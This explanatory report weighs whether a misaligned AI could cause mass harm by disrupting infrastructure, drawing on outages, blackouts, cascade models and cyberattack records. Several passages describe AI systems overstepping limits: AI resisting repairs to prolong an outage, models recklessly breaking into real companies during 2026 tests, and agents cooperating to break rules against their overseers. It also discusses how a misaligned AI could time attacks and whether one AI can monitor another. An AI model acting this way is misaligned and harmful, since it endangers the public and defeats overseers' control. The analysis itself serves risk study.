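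The companies have not named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't judge how much of the internet relies on them. Nothing public suggests that the discoveries have caused an outage or that one is imminent. A more immediate risk is that organisations will break their own services by replacing the old cryptography in a hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

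### How an outage hurts people

An internet outage can injure or kill people by cutting off payments, medical records, warnings or calls for help. The effects depend on whether there is another way to provide these services.

The Rogers outage stopped Interac, Canada's debit card network, so even customers of other phone companies couldn't pay by debit card. Most of them could use cash or a credit card for a day. A week without electronic payments would be much harder for people with little cash.

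Hospitals can treat patients without computers, but more slowly. During the CrowdStrike outage, some hospitals postponed operations because they couldn't open patients' records. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 American hospitals, about a third of those they examined. They did not establish whether any patients died as a result. In October 2026, a power failure at a Google data centre in London caused problems for hospitals, courts, banks and other customers for about six hours, according to Haranas.

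The Microsoft outage may have contributed to injuries at a hotel in a German theme park. A fault in a swimming pool's dosing system released too much chlorine and injured 15 guests, four of whom went to hospital. The operator said the outage had stopped an automatic email warning from arriving (EconoTimes, *German Hotel Operator Says Chlorine Alert Failed Amid Microsoft Outage; 15 Hurt*, 2026). The outage did not cause the dosing fault, and it's unclear whether staff would have read the email in time, so *Microsoft's Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* (Wilkins, 2026) goes too far in describing the injuries as a direct result of the outage. Still, the hotel had relied on ordinary email for a safety warning, and other organisations may do the same without realising it.

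Network failures most clearly lead to deaths when people can't reach emergency services. Many Rogers customers couldn't reach 911. The CrowdStrike update disabled dispatch computers in several US states, and some dispatchers went back to pen and paper. In Australia, a faulty upgrade at the phone company Optus in September 2025 blocked about 450 emergency calls over roughly 13 hours, and officials linked at least two deaths to the failure.

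An operator can avoid deaths by accepting enormous inconvenience, as when aircraft are grounded. The FAA's loss of radar data could have been deadly if flights had continued as normal, but stopping departures limited the danger. A hospital or an emergency call centre can't suspend its work in the same way.

### A national outage lasting days

A national outage lasting several days is plausible. One mistake at the telecom company Rogers disrupted much of Canada for a day, Tonga lost its undersea internet cable for five weeks, and governments have cut off whole countries for days. A small country with one dominant phone company could lose most of its connections through a single failure. In a large country with several independent networks, an AI would have to disrupt more than one of them or a supplier they all used.

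An agent that controlled a large phone company's network could also cause an outage by making the same kind of mistake that Rogers engineers made. If engineers could shut the agent out and reverse its changes, they would probably restore basic service within a day or two. But as with the ports, an AI that resisted repairs could prolong the outage.

The Optus failure gives a very rough estimate of how many people die when emergency calls fail. Two deaths among 450 blocked calls is about one death per 225 calls. Canadians make about 12 million emergency calls a year, or 33,000 a day. If half of them failed for three days, about 50,000 calls would go unanswered, and at the same rate about 220 people would die.

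That estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, because a rate based on two deaths is unreliable. It may be too high because some of those who died might not have survived anyway, and many callers would find another phone or drive to a hospital. But it also leaves out deaths from delayed treatment and missed warnings. A toll of about 200 would pass California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, though a famine would kill far more people.

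### A worldwide outage lasting weeks

A worldwide internet outage lasting weeks is much less likely and has no precedent. Even the Microsoft outage, which affected people in dozens of countries, left other companies' networks and email working. Independent operators use different equipment and can disconnect from a neighbouring network that is causing trouble. They could restore local service first and reconnect to the rest of the world later.

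A misaligned AI would also have trouble sustaining such an outage. If it needed the internet to reach the computers it was disrupting, it would lose access to more of them with every network that went down. It might already have copies in many places, but they would have difficulty coordinating once cut off from one another.

The strongest reason not to rule out a widespread internet failure is that some faults need repair by hand. If a technician can fix 50 computers a day, repairing the 8.5 million machines in the CrowdStrike outage would take 17,000 technicians ten days. If a fault disabled 100 times as many, the same workforce would need 1,000 days. In practice, owners would repair many machines themselves, and technicians would start with hospitals, phone networks and power companies, so essential services would return long before everything was fixed, unless an AI kept disabling the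 repaired machines.

If a worldwide outage lasted for weeks, the greatest danger would probably be to supplies of food and medicine. Warehouses everywhere would have to send out standard loads at the same time, while payments were failing and there were fewer ways to call for help. The death toll could be far larger than in a national outage, but past outages have been too short to support an estimate.

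A long power failure seems more likely to cause such an outage than software alone. Many mobile phone masts have batteries that last only hours, and data centres have generators that need refuelling after a few days. Once these backups ran out, the internet would fail across the affected area even if nobody had interfered with it, and engineers trying to restore power would lose one of their main ways to communicate.

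## Why do failures spread, and why is the damage hard to bound?

Power stations need communications to coordinate their output, and communications networks need electricity. Because of this interdependence, a failure in one system can spread to the other and prolong the original failure. For example, a blackout can shut down a phone network, and without phones, engineers take longer to restore power.

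Services can also fail together in other ways. A common-cause failure comes from a shared weakness, such as the faulty update in the CrowdStrike outage. A cascading failure spreads from one system to others that depend on it, as when a power cut stops a town's water pumps. An escalating failure occurs when one disruption makes a separate one worse, as when a fuel shortage delays crews repairing storm damage.

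Different failures need different protection. A generator can keep a water pump running when the grid fails, but it won't help if the pump itself fails because of a fault shared by every pump of that model.

### Four kinds of interdependence

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) set out the standard classification of interdependencies as physical, cyber, geographic or logical. Penn State World Campus reprints the paper's explanations in its course material.

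Two systems are physically interdependent if each needs something the other supplies, as when a railway brings coal to the power station that supplies its electricity. A system has a cyber interdependence if it relies on information from computer networks, as a freight railway does when computers direct its wagons. Systems are geographically interdependent if they are in the same place. If a bridge carries both a power line and an internet cable, one fire could cut both. Logical interdependence covers all other links, including those that work through people's decisions. Cheap petrol can encourage more people to drive on holiday, which causes traffic jams.

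The word "interdependence" fits some of these links only loosely. The power line and the cable on the bridge don't depend on each other, for example, so a fire that cut both would be a common-cause failure, not a cascade. Logical links are easy to overlook because they don't appear on an engineer's diagram. A rumour that the power will stay off for weeks could empty shops even if their deliveries were arriving normally.

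Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly also cite the 1998 failure of a single satellite, Galaxy 4, which silenced most pagers in the United States, including those of many doctors. Few hospitals would have thought they needed a satellite to treat patients.

### A model in which two networks collapse together

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) sets out the best-known theory of how interdependent systems collapse. The paper found that two networks that depend on each other can collapse after losses that either could survive alone.

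Imagine a network of power stations and a network of computers that control them. Each station has its own computer, which gets its electricity from that station. Within each network, each member has random links to an average of k others. A station works only if its computer works and the station is still connected to the main group of working stations. The same rule applies to the computers.

If some stations fail at random, the computers they power fail too. These losses cut some of the surviving stations off from the main group, so those stations and their computers stop working. The computer network then starts to break up, which stops more stations. This continues until the failures stop spreading or nothing is left of either network.

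Let p be the share of stations left after the first failure and P the share still working at the end. In very large networks:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

The term exp(−kP) is the chance that none of a station's links leads to the surviving group, so the expression in brackets is the chance that at least one does. The model squares it because the station and its computer must both have such a link. For one network on its own, the formula is the same without the square. If each member has four links on average, the two formulas give these results:

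| Share left after the first failure | Final share, one network alone | Final share, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

A pair of interdependent networks collapses when p, the share of stations left, falls below 2.4554/k, where k is the number of links per station. A single network collapses below 1/k. With four links per station, the pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent of its stations, while a single network can lose almost 75 per cent and still have a small group of stations working.

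As the first failure gets larger, the surviving share of a single network shrinks gradually to zero, while that of two interdependent networks drops suddenly from about 31 per cent to zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, treats the abrupt collapse as a characteristic difference between interdependent and isolated networks.

The collapse could be hard to see coming. If 60 per cent of the stations survive the first failure, the share still working falls to 53 per cent, then 43, 39 and 36. The losses get smaller for a while, so the damage might seem to be levelling off, but then they grow again until no stations work.

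Many real networks have a few hubs with far more links than other members. Hubs help a single network survive random failures, which are unlikely to hit them. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a member of the other that has few links and is easily cut off. If two networks have the same average number of links per member, the one with more hubs also has more of these poorly connected members.

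The model produces a severe collapse because every station depends completely on one computer. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) also covers networks that depend only partly on each other, where the collapse can be gradual.

### Why a real grid may behave differently

In a real grid, a power station usually keeps running when its communications fail, but operators at the control centre can no longer monitor or direct it. Most of the communications equipment also has batteries. The simple model leaves out the main reason for connecting a grid to a communications network, which is to let operators stop a cascade.

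*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether these omissions matter. It added a communications network to a model of the Polish power grid, which had 2,383 points, such as substations. The two networks had similar layouts. In the main test, 5 per cent of the points failed at random. Electricity then shifted to other lines and overloaded some, which could be hundreds of miles away. Every simulated minute, a control centre calculated the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloads, and sent orders to every point it could still reach.

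The team varied how much of the grid had a communications link and ran each case 1,000 times. They measured how often the grid could still meet at least half of the original demand.

The effect of adding links between the power grid and the communications network depended on how a failure in one affected the other. In the most pessimistic version of the model, a communications failure immediately cut off the generators and customers at that point, and more links made the grid more fragile. Korkali and colleagues consider this version unrealistic. More links always made the grid more robust when communications had perfect backup power. They also helped in an intermediate version, where communications became more likely to fail as the local area lost more power.

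Another model suggests that a moderate number of links is best. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), adding some connections between two power grids reduced the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70 per cent, because its neighbour could absorb extra load. Adding too many increased the risk again, partly because the neighbour's own failures then spread more easily. In simulations by Korkali and colleagues, by contrast, the best choice was either no links or as many as possible.

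Their model is more realistic about grids, but its simplified equations treat voltage as constant, so it can't show a voltage collapse. It covers at most 30 minutes, which is too short to include repairs. It also assumes the control centre is trying to help. If a misaligned AI were giving the orders, the links that normally stop a cascade could help spread one.

### Two national blackouts

Researchers who study interdependent networks often cite Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003 as an example of power and communications networks causing each other to fail. The official investigation found that the blackout began with overloaded power lines.

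The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), by UCTE, the association that coordinated much of Europe's grid, describes how the failure of one power line led to the failure of another. A heavily loaded line in Switzerland failed at 3.01 am after electricity jumped from it to a tree. Other lines took over the load, and one of them could safely carry the extra power for only about 15 minutes. The operators didn't know about this limit. They phoned their Italian colleagues after 10 minutes, and Italy took another 10 minutes to reduce its imports and didn't reduce them enough. At 3.25, the overheated line sagged towards a tree and failed too.

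About 12 seconds later, automatic protection had cut Italy off from the rest of the European grid. Italy had been importing about a quarter of its electricity, and its grid collapsed within two and a half minutes. More than 56 million people in Italy and parts of Switzerland lost power, according to the computer scientist Chris Johnson.

The same disconnection helped to contain the failure. The rest of Europe suddenly had more electricity than it needed, but its grid coped. Communications failures also played a different role from the one in the simple model. Korkali and colleagues point out that these failures reportedly hampered the restoration of power, which prolonged the blackout but is not the same as spreading it.

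The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was even faster, cascading in about 90 seconds according to the trade publication Digital Substation. ENTSO-E (2026), the current association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which blamed many interacting factors, including poor voltage control, swings in the flow of power and generators that disconnected. TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* notes that France had only brief disturbances in a small area of the south-west.

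| | Italy, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final collapse | 2.5 minutes after separation from the European grid | About 90 seconds |
| What failed | The grid in mainland Italy and Sicily | The grid in mainland Spain and Portugal |
| What held | The rest of the European grid | Nearly all of the grid beyond the two countries |
| Time to restore power | About 18 hours | 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain |
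| Source | UCTE | Digital Substation, TSCNET |

Neither Buldyrev's model nor Korkali's would have been a reliable guide to the two blackouts. Both grids collapsed suddenly, as Buldyrev's model predicts, but this only weakly supports the model because a grid can collapse suddenly for purely electrical reasons. Korkali's model can't represent voltage problems, which contributed to both blackouts.

A power station needs electricity to start up, and only some can start without outside help. UCTE found that the Italian blackout might have been shorter if more stations had started without outside help or had kept themselves running after disconnecting from the grid. Power had returned to every region by 9.40 pm, but Johnson reports that disruption lasted more than 48 hours, with planned local power cuts to keep demand below supply.

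Both countries' neighbours still had power, and Spain used electricity from France and Morocco to restart its grid. Neither blackout destroyed much equipment. Recovery can take much longer when a grid is already in poor condition, as in Venezuela in 2019. News reports linked only a handful of deaths to the Iberian blackout, though such counts can miss people who died because an existing illness got worse.

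### Why nobody can give a reliable maximum

The maximum number of people a blackout could affect is fairly easy to estimate, because it can't exceed the population. Blackouts in Italy, Spain and Portugal reached nearly everyone within minutes, but ended within a day or so. It is much harder to estimate how long a blackout could last, and most of the deaths in a severe case would depend on its duration.

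*Business Blackout*, a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, estimates the cost of a severe blackout. In its scenario, a cyberattack cuts off power to 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC. Insurance Journal reports that the estimated cost to the US economy is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. That is about $2,600 for each person who loses power, or more than $10,700 in the most extreme version.

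In the scenario, the damage spreads to other services. Ports close, electric water pumps stop, transport breaks down, and more people die as health and safety systems fail. In the milder version, insurers would pay $21.4 billion, less than a tenth of the total loss. The estimates cover only the cost of such an attack, not its likelihood. The highest is more than four times the lowest, even though they all assume that 93 million people are affected.

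The size of the first fault is a poor guide to how much damage will follow. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied several large blackouts, including those in Italy and North America in 2003, and found that each began with something trivial, such as a power line touching a tree, which other problems then made worse. Such contact is common and usually harmless, so an engineer who saw only the first fault could not have known that millions of people were about to lose power.

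Nobody has a complete map of how these systems depend on each other. A water company probably knows who supplies its electricity, but it may not know which phone network the electricity company's repair crews use, or where that network gets fuel for its generators. *System and Sector Interdependencies* cites a warning from a US government commission in the 1990s that such dependencies could go unrecognised until a major failure. Companies may also keep this information secret for commercial or security reasons, and any map goes out of date when a company changes suppliers.

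Repairs can depend on the services that have failed, as happened in the Facebook and Rogers outages. Crews restoring power need working phones, passable roads and fuel, but petrol stations need electricity to pump that fuel. People can get around this with radios, spare generators and outside help, as long as there is enough for everyone who needs it. But a plan that allows two days for each repair may be far too optimistic if every crew is waiting for another.

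Past losses may also be a poor guide to future ones. Records of North American blackouts suggest that their sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. Human height roughly follows a bell curve, so nobody is ten times as tall as average, but wealth is heavy-tailed, and some people are millions of times richer than average.

Suppose every serious outage costs at least $1 billion, and the chance that one costs more than x billion dollars is about 1/x. An outage costing more than $100 billion is then about ten times rarer than one costing more than $10 billion, but it does roughly ten times as much damage. The average cost is about $4.7 billion if the worst possible outage costs $100 billion, and about $6.9 billion if the worst costs $1 trillion. Hardly any outages would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, so decades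 of records might not show which limit is right.

These numbers are invented. Losses can have a heavy tail and still have a limit. The records contain no national blackout lasting months, so we can't tell from them whether the pattern continues to that scale. A long outage might be even rarer than the pattern suggests because people would make enormous efforts to end it.

### What linked failures do to the odds

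Expected losses still add up when failures are linked. Suppose ten ports each have a 1 per cent chance of closing in a given year, and each closure costs $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year (10 × 0.01 × $100 million), whether the closures are independent or all have the same cause.

| | Independent closures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
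| Chance that at least one port closes | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten close | Practically zero | 1% |

A single shared cause changes how the losses are distributed. Most years pass without trouble, but a bad year costs $1 billion. If the yearly chance of a joint closure is 1 per cent, there is about a 61 per cent chance that it won't happen in 50 years. A long period without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the ports are safe.

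The example assumes that a closure costs the same however many other ports close. Ships can go to another port if one closes, but not if all ten do. If each closure cost $300 million when all ten ports closed together, the expected loss with a shared cause would rise to $30 million a year. Deaths can also depend on what else has failed. A town might survive a week without water if lorries can bring supplies, or a week without lorries if the taps work, but a week without either could kill many people. Adding up separate estimates for water, food and transport would leave out this combined effect.

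### What AI could add

AI could create new connections between services that used to be separate. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, identifies several ways advanced AI could help failures spread in critical infrastructure.

One reason failures spread is that organizations rely on the same AI models. If a power company, a port and a food distributor all use one company's AI, a fault in it could affect all three at once, even if they have no other connection. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that shared models could turn isolated failures into correlated ones. There is some evidence that copies of a model make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company in four separate runs. A group of human managers would probably make more varied mistakes.

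Companies that share a model will not necessarily fail together, because they give their AI systems different instructions, data and permissions. A fault that stops one company's deliveries might have no effect on another's. Thapa and colleagues also note that dependence on common software is an old problem, which a few widely used models could make worse.

AI could also leave operators less time to respond to a failure. Thapa and colleagues argue that physical failures spread over hours, whereas AI systems could pass on a failure as fast as they make decisions. This overstates the difference, since the Spanish grid collapsed in about 90 seconds with no AI involved. But in 2003 the Swiss operators had 24 minutes between the first line failure and the second, and the Italian operators had about 14 minutes after the Swiss phoned them. Both might have had less time if AI systems had been making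 decisions on each side of the border. AI could also help in such an emergency. For example, a program that warned the Swiss operators about the 15-minute limit might have prevented the blackout.

AI systems meant to protect infrastructure could make a disturbance worse, particularly if two of them keep reacting to each other. For example, if the grid is short of power, one system might cut demand while another increases supply. Together they might overshoot, and then both might reverse and overshoot again. Automation without AI can also do this kind of damage. In Microsoft's outage of November 2026, the automatic system that moved traffic away from frozen servers helped to overload others.

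The evidence for most of this is thin. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources in detail and found that 157 had relevant evidence about new abilities to attack or defend, but only 23 had evidence about how AI failures spread between systems. They say evidence on spread is sparse partly because such cascades are hard to observe.

AI could also leave society less able to cope with a failure. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) argues that the harms AI causes could interact and do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. He focuses mainly on harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment, and assumes that no AI has unlimited ambitions.

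Several of these harms could weaken the response to the others. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience, and Bales points out that at its peak, Covid left the UK's health services with little spare capacity. Disinformation could make people distrust official warnings, so fewer might obey a notice to boil their water if the supply became unsafe. Bales also suggests that an AI would need less ability to take over a society already in crisis.

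Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve more study, and deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. Bales also acknowledges that interactions can reduce harm, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents others. The paper therefore gives a reason to consider AI's harms together, but no way to calculate how much worse they would be in combination.

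A misaligned AI that was trying to cause disruption could adapt, unlike the random failures in the network models or the accidents that grid operators mainly plan for. Europe's basic safety rule requires a grid to survive the loss of any single part, and UCTE found that the system was complying with this rule just before Italy's blackout began. An AI could cause several failures at once, wait until a system was already under strain, or respond to what repair crews were doing.

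An AI would still have trouble predicting the results of a disruption, because the undocumented connections that surprise operators would surprise it too unless it had much better information. In 2003, Swiss operators with direct access to grid data failed to foresee a collapse that was less than half an hour away. An AI could not count on a small disruption becoming a national one, though it might cause a national disruption by mistake.

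## How likely is mass harm by this route?

No publicly known cyberattack has killed large numbers of people, although criminals and governments have been attacking computers for decades. This is the best reason to doubt that a misaligned AI would cause mass harm by disrupting infrastructure. But people carried out those attacks, and some of what held them back might not hold back an AI.

### The case for doubt

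Cyberattacks have contributed to some deaths. In 2025, a London hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death during a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier the year before. American health researchers estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed 42 to 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, between 2016 and 2021. The full toll is probably higher, because younger patients use hospitals too, but it was spread across many separate attacks over six years.

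The financial record is also fairly reassuring. Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026) adds up the economic losses from 24 "cyber catastrophes" since 1998, each of which hit many victims and cost at least $800 million after adjusting for inflation. The total is about $356 billion, compared with about $320 billion for natural disasters in 2024 alone. More than four-fifths of the cyber losses date from 1998 to 2004, and no event since 2009 has reached the average of $14.8 billion per event. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts the damage caused by governments at $40 billion over 26 years, a small part of the total.

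Johansmeyer admits that the data are poor. Ten of the 24 events have only one estimate or several identical ones, and many figures come from lists of "worst viruses" on company websites. Estimates for NotPetya, the program that disrupted Maersk, run from $3 billion to $57 billion. Johansmeyer points out that security firms and publishers gain from alarming figures, so the true losses may be even smaller.

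More importantly, financial losses are a poor guide to deaths. Two email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, account for about two-fifths of the study's total losses, and neither is known to have killed anyone. The study also leaves out attacks with a single victim, however large, so it might omit an attack on one city's water utility.

Little historical data supports forecasts of much larger losses. In 2023, Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which an attack on the world's financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years, roughly ten times the total for all 24 events. Johansmeyer doubts that anyone can extrapolate so far from so little data. Slides from January 2026, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost*, conclude that "cataclysmic events have not featured and are unlikely to". Smaller catastrophes may be getting more common, but in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer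 considers their cost "completely manageable".

One explanation for these modest losses is that people can reverse most of the damage. Johansmeyer compares cyberattacks with Hurricane Ida, which left tens of thousands of places needing physical repair, many of them hard to reach because of debris. After a cyberattack, engineers can often copy one software fix to thousands of machines, though the CrowdStrike outage showed that they sometimes have to visit each one.

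### Why hackers did less than missiles in Ukraine

Russia has some of the world's most capable hackers, and it has been in conflict with Ukraine since 2014. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but power was back within about six hours. In December 2023, almost two years into the full-scale invasion, an attack on Ukraine's largest mobile operator interrupted service for millions of people for days. Russian missiles and drones have done far more damage to the power supply than hacking has. They destroyed power stations and large transformers, which are slow to replace, and left much of the country with scheduled blackouts.

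Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, offered an explanation in 2021, before the full-scale invasion. Hackers have to work through systems that belong to their victim, and usually have to stay hidden while they do it. This takes effort and limits three things:

- speed, the time from the start of an operation to its first effects
- intensity, which covers how badly it affects each target and how many targets it affects
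- control over the targeted system and over what happens to it

Making a cyberattack faster, more damaging or easier to control tends to make it worse in the other two respects. Hackers who must act next week have to use whatever access they already have, so they may manage only a brief outage. If they release a program that spreads by itself, it may reach thousands of companies, but they can't choose which ones. NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military, also hit some firms in Russia.

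Maschmeyer tested this theory on five major disruptive operations in the Ukraine conflict and found that it held. Ukraine was a demanding test because a leading cyber power had years to practise against a much weaker opponent. Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”* that the assessment "ignores several key factors". Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*. He accepted that cyber operations can be used in many settings, but argued that they tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is.

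Thomas Rid, another prominent sceptic, argued in "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" (2012) that an act of war must be violent, serve a purpose and be political, and that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. He classed cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. This is partly an argument about the meaning of "war", and it gives little reassurance about accidents, because a blackout could kill thousands of people without being an act of war.

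### What could AI change?

Past attackers had too few skilled people, and most had reasons not to kill anyone. A ransomware gang wants its victims to stay in business and pay. A government that caused a famine abroad would risk a war. The small amount of harm recorded so far might therefore reflect the attackers' motives and shortage of skilled people more than how well infrastructure can withstand attack.

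AI is already easing attackers' shortage of skill. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, considers it "almost certain" that AI will multiply what attackers can do with the skills they have (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The NCSC expects attackers to use AI mostly to expand existing techniques, not to find new weaknesses (ABC News, 2026, *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*). This is still a concern because existing techniques work well. In the year to August 2026, 88 per cent of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four familiar ways.

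No cyberattack caused mass deaths from 1998 to 2024, but that record would be less relevant if attempts became much more common. If the yearly chance of such an attack had been 10 per cent, the chance of 27 years without one would have been only about 6 per cent (0.9²⁷), so the record is good evidence that the risk was lower than that. But it can't rule out a yearly chance of 2 per cent, or one attack every 50 years on average, because the chance of 27 clear years would then have been 58 per cent. If attackers made ten times as many attempts and each was as likely to succeed as before, that 2 per cent would rise to about 18 per cent.

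That calculation treats every attempt as equally dangerous, which is too pessimistic if most of the extra attempts are crude. Defenders will also have AI. In the July 2026 Windows on Theory essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard argues that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Companies often neglect security because programmers' time is expensive, and AI makes that time cheaper. A hospital that can't afford security staff could use AI agents to monitor its network day and night. But the researcher accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner. Also, a utility that can't replace its old equipment may not benefit much from better software.

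Restraint is harder to judge. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors", so a gang that wants a ransom today will still want one when it has better tools. Some human attackers already show little restraint. The UK and the EU blame Russia's FSB security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's power grid, which could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had succeeded.

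A misaligned AI might not fear prison or retaliation. Because it needs the power grid, it would have some reason for caution if it planned ahead, but the models that broke into real companies during tests in 2026 were reckless in pursuit of small goals. An AI without a person's reasons for restraint might do harm that a human attacker would have avoided, even if it didn't want to hurt anyone.

### How much of the record survives?

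The ability to reverse damage is probably the protection that a misaligned AI would weaken least. Engineers can restore a port's records from a backup whether a person or an AI deleted them. Recovery is harder if the attacker breaks equipment or keeps undoing the repairs. Human hackers have occasionally broken equipment, most famously in Iran, where the Stuxnet program destroyed about a thousand uranium centrifuges around 2010. Undoing repairs for months takes a great deal of skilled labour, which AI could make much cheaper.

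Maschmeyer's trade-offs would only partly hold. AI could shorten the preparation, so an attacker might gain speed without giving up as much intensity or control. An operation would still get harder to hide as it reached more systems, because somebody might notice it in any of them. Poor control would also remain a serious obstacle for an AI that wanted a precise result, such as disabling a country's ports while keeping the AI's own data centres running. It would add to the danger from an AI that did damage by accident.

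The case for scepticism is therefore stronger for a deliberate bid for power than for a reckless agent. Maschmeyer expects cyber operations to work badly for important goals, such as a lasting takeover. The Windows on Theory essay gives another reason to think a deliberate attack is less likely. It describes current models as having "bounded misalignment", meaning they may misread a task or break rules to finish it, but don't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If this is right, one AI can usually be trusted to monitor another.

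The incidents of 2026 mostly fit that description, because the models were trying to complete exercises or raise test scores. But OpenAI's agents cooperated in breaking the rules, so a shared task may be enough to make copies of a model work together against their overseers. The essay also concedes that bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful where the stakes are high.

### What do the forecasts cover?

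In its annual review of 3 November 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 at least one ransomware attack on critical infrastructure will involve malware that relies on AI, Constantin reports. The NCSC also wrote that China, Russia and other states will by then highly likely "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals".

On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "likely" means a chance of 55 to 75 per cent, and "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent. News reports can lose this precision. The ABC News headline says the UK "will" face AI cyberattacks, while the article says it "will likely" face them.

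The first forecast could come true without any harm to the public, because one ransomware attack on an infrastructure company's office computers would be enough. The second could come true through spying alone. Both forecasts are about people who use AI as a tool, so neither gives the chance that a misaligned AI will disrupt infrastructure.

In June, the head of the NCSC said that by 2028 attackers are highly likely to use AI against "known vulnerabilities in legacy technology" in critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC judged that building AI into infrastructure almost certainly gives attackers more to aim at. That would also give a misaligned AI more opportunities, although the NCSC was writing about human adversaries.

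The British think tank Chatham House warned in *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) that a "cascading cyber crisis" could spread quickly across essential services and supply chains if the UK doesn't improve its defences. It didn't give a probability.

An attack on supermarket refrigeration in October 2026 shows that a food supply crisis could fall far short of mass harm. Hackers, working without AI, raised refrigeration temperatures in French shops, and food thawed. The same weakness affected refrigeration elsewhere in Europe, including the UK, where NCSC staff worked through the night to warn organisations. The attackers reached the food supply of several countries, but the damage was spoiled food, which shops can replace as long as deliveries continue.

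Broader forecasts about AI cover too many dangers to settle the question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median chance of 12 per cent that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period before 2100. People with a strong record of accurate forecasting put it at about 2 per cent. These estimates covered every route, including engineered diseases and wars, and only deaths on that scale, so we can't infer from them the chance of an infrastructure failure that kills ten thousand people. The forecasters also gave their answers before AI could do most of what it can do now.

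### Estimating a risk with no history

The likelihood of mass harm by a misaligned AI is hard to estimate because there is no record of past cases like the one insurers use to price car accidents, and many of the published scenarios have too little detail to replace one. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, complain that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in "comparatively vague" terms. They say the researchers show that a catastrophe is conceivable but don't explain how an AI's misaligned goals would lead to large-scale damage. Stix and colleagues' review supports this complaint, since most of the scenarios they found had too little detail to estimate their cost.

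*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make such scenarios more useful, and begins by comparing AI with medicine. When a company tests a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, the harm may be one that nobody has thought of yet, so nobody can estimate its probability. People also tend to infer future risks only from what has already happened. The paper calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet, who wrote that people take the biggest thing of each kind they have seen to be the biggest there is.

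Their method divides the work among three groups. The first writes detailed stories of catastrophes, including what causes each one and what might stop it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats. The US government already does something similar for terrorism by asking insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack on Atlanta.

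The simplest version of the mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss up to time t is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen at a steady rate and their sizes don't depend on that rate, the expected loss is the rate multiplied by the time and the average loss per catastrophe. Estimating that average requires some idea of what could go wrong.

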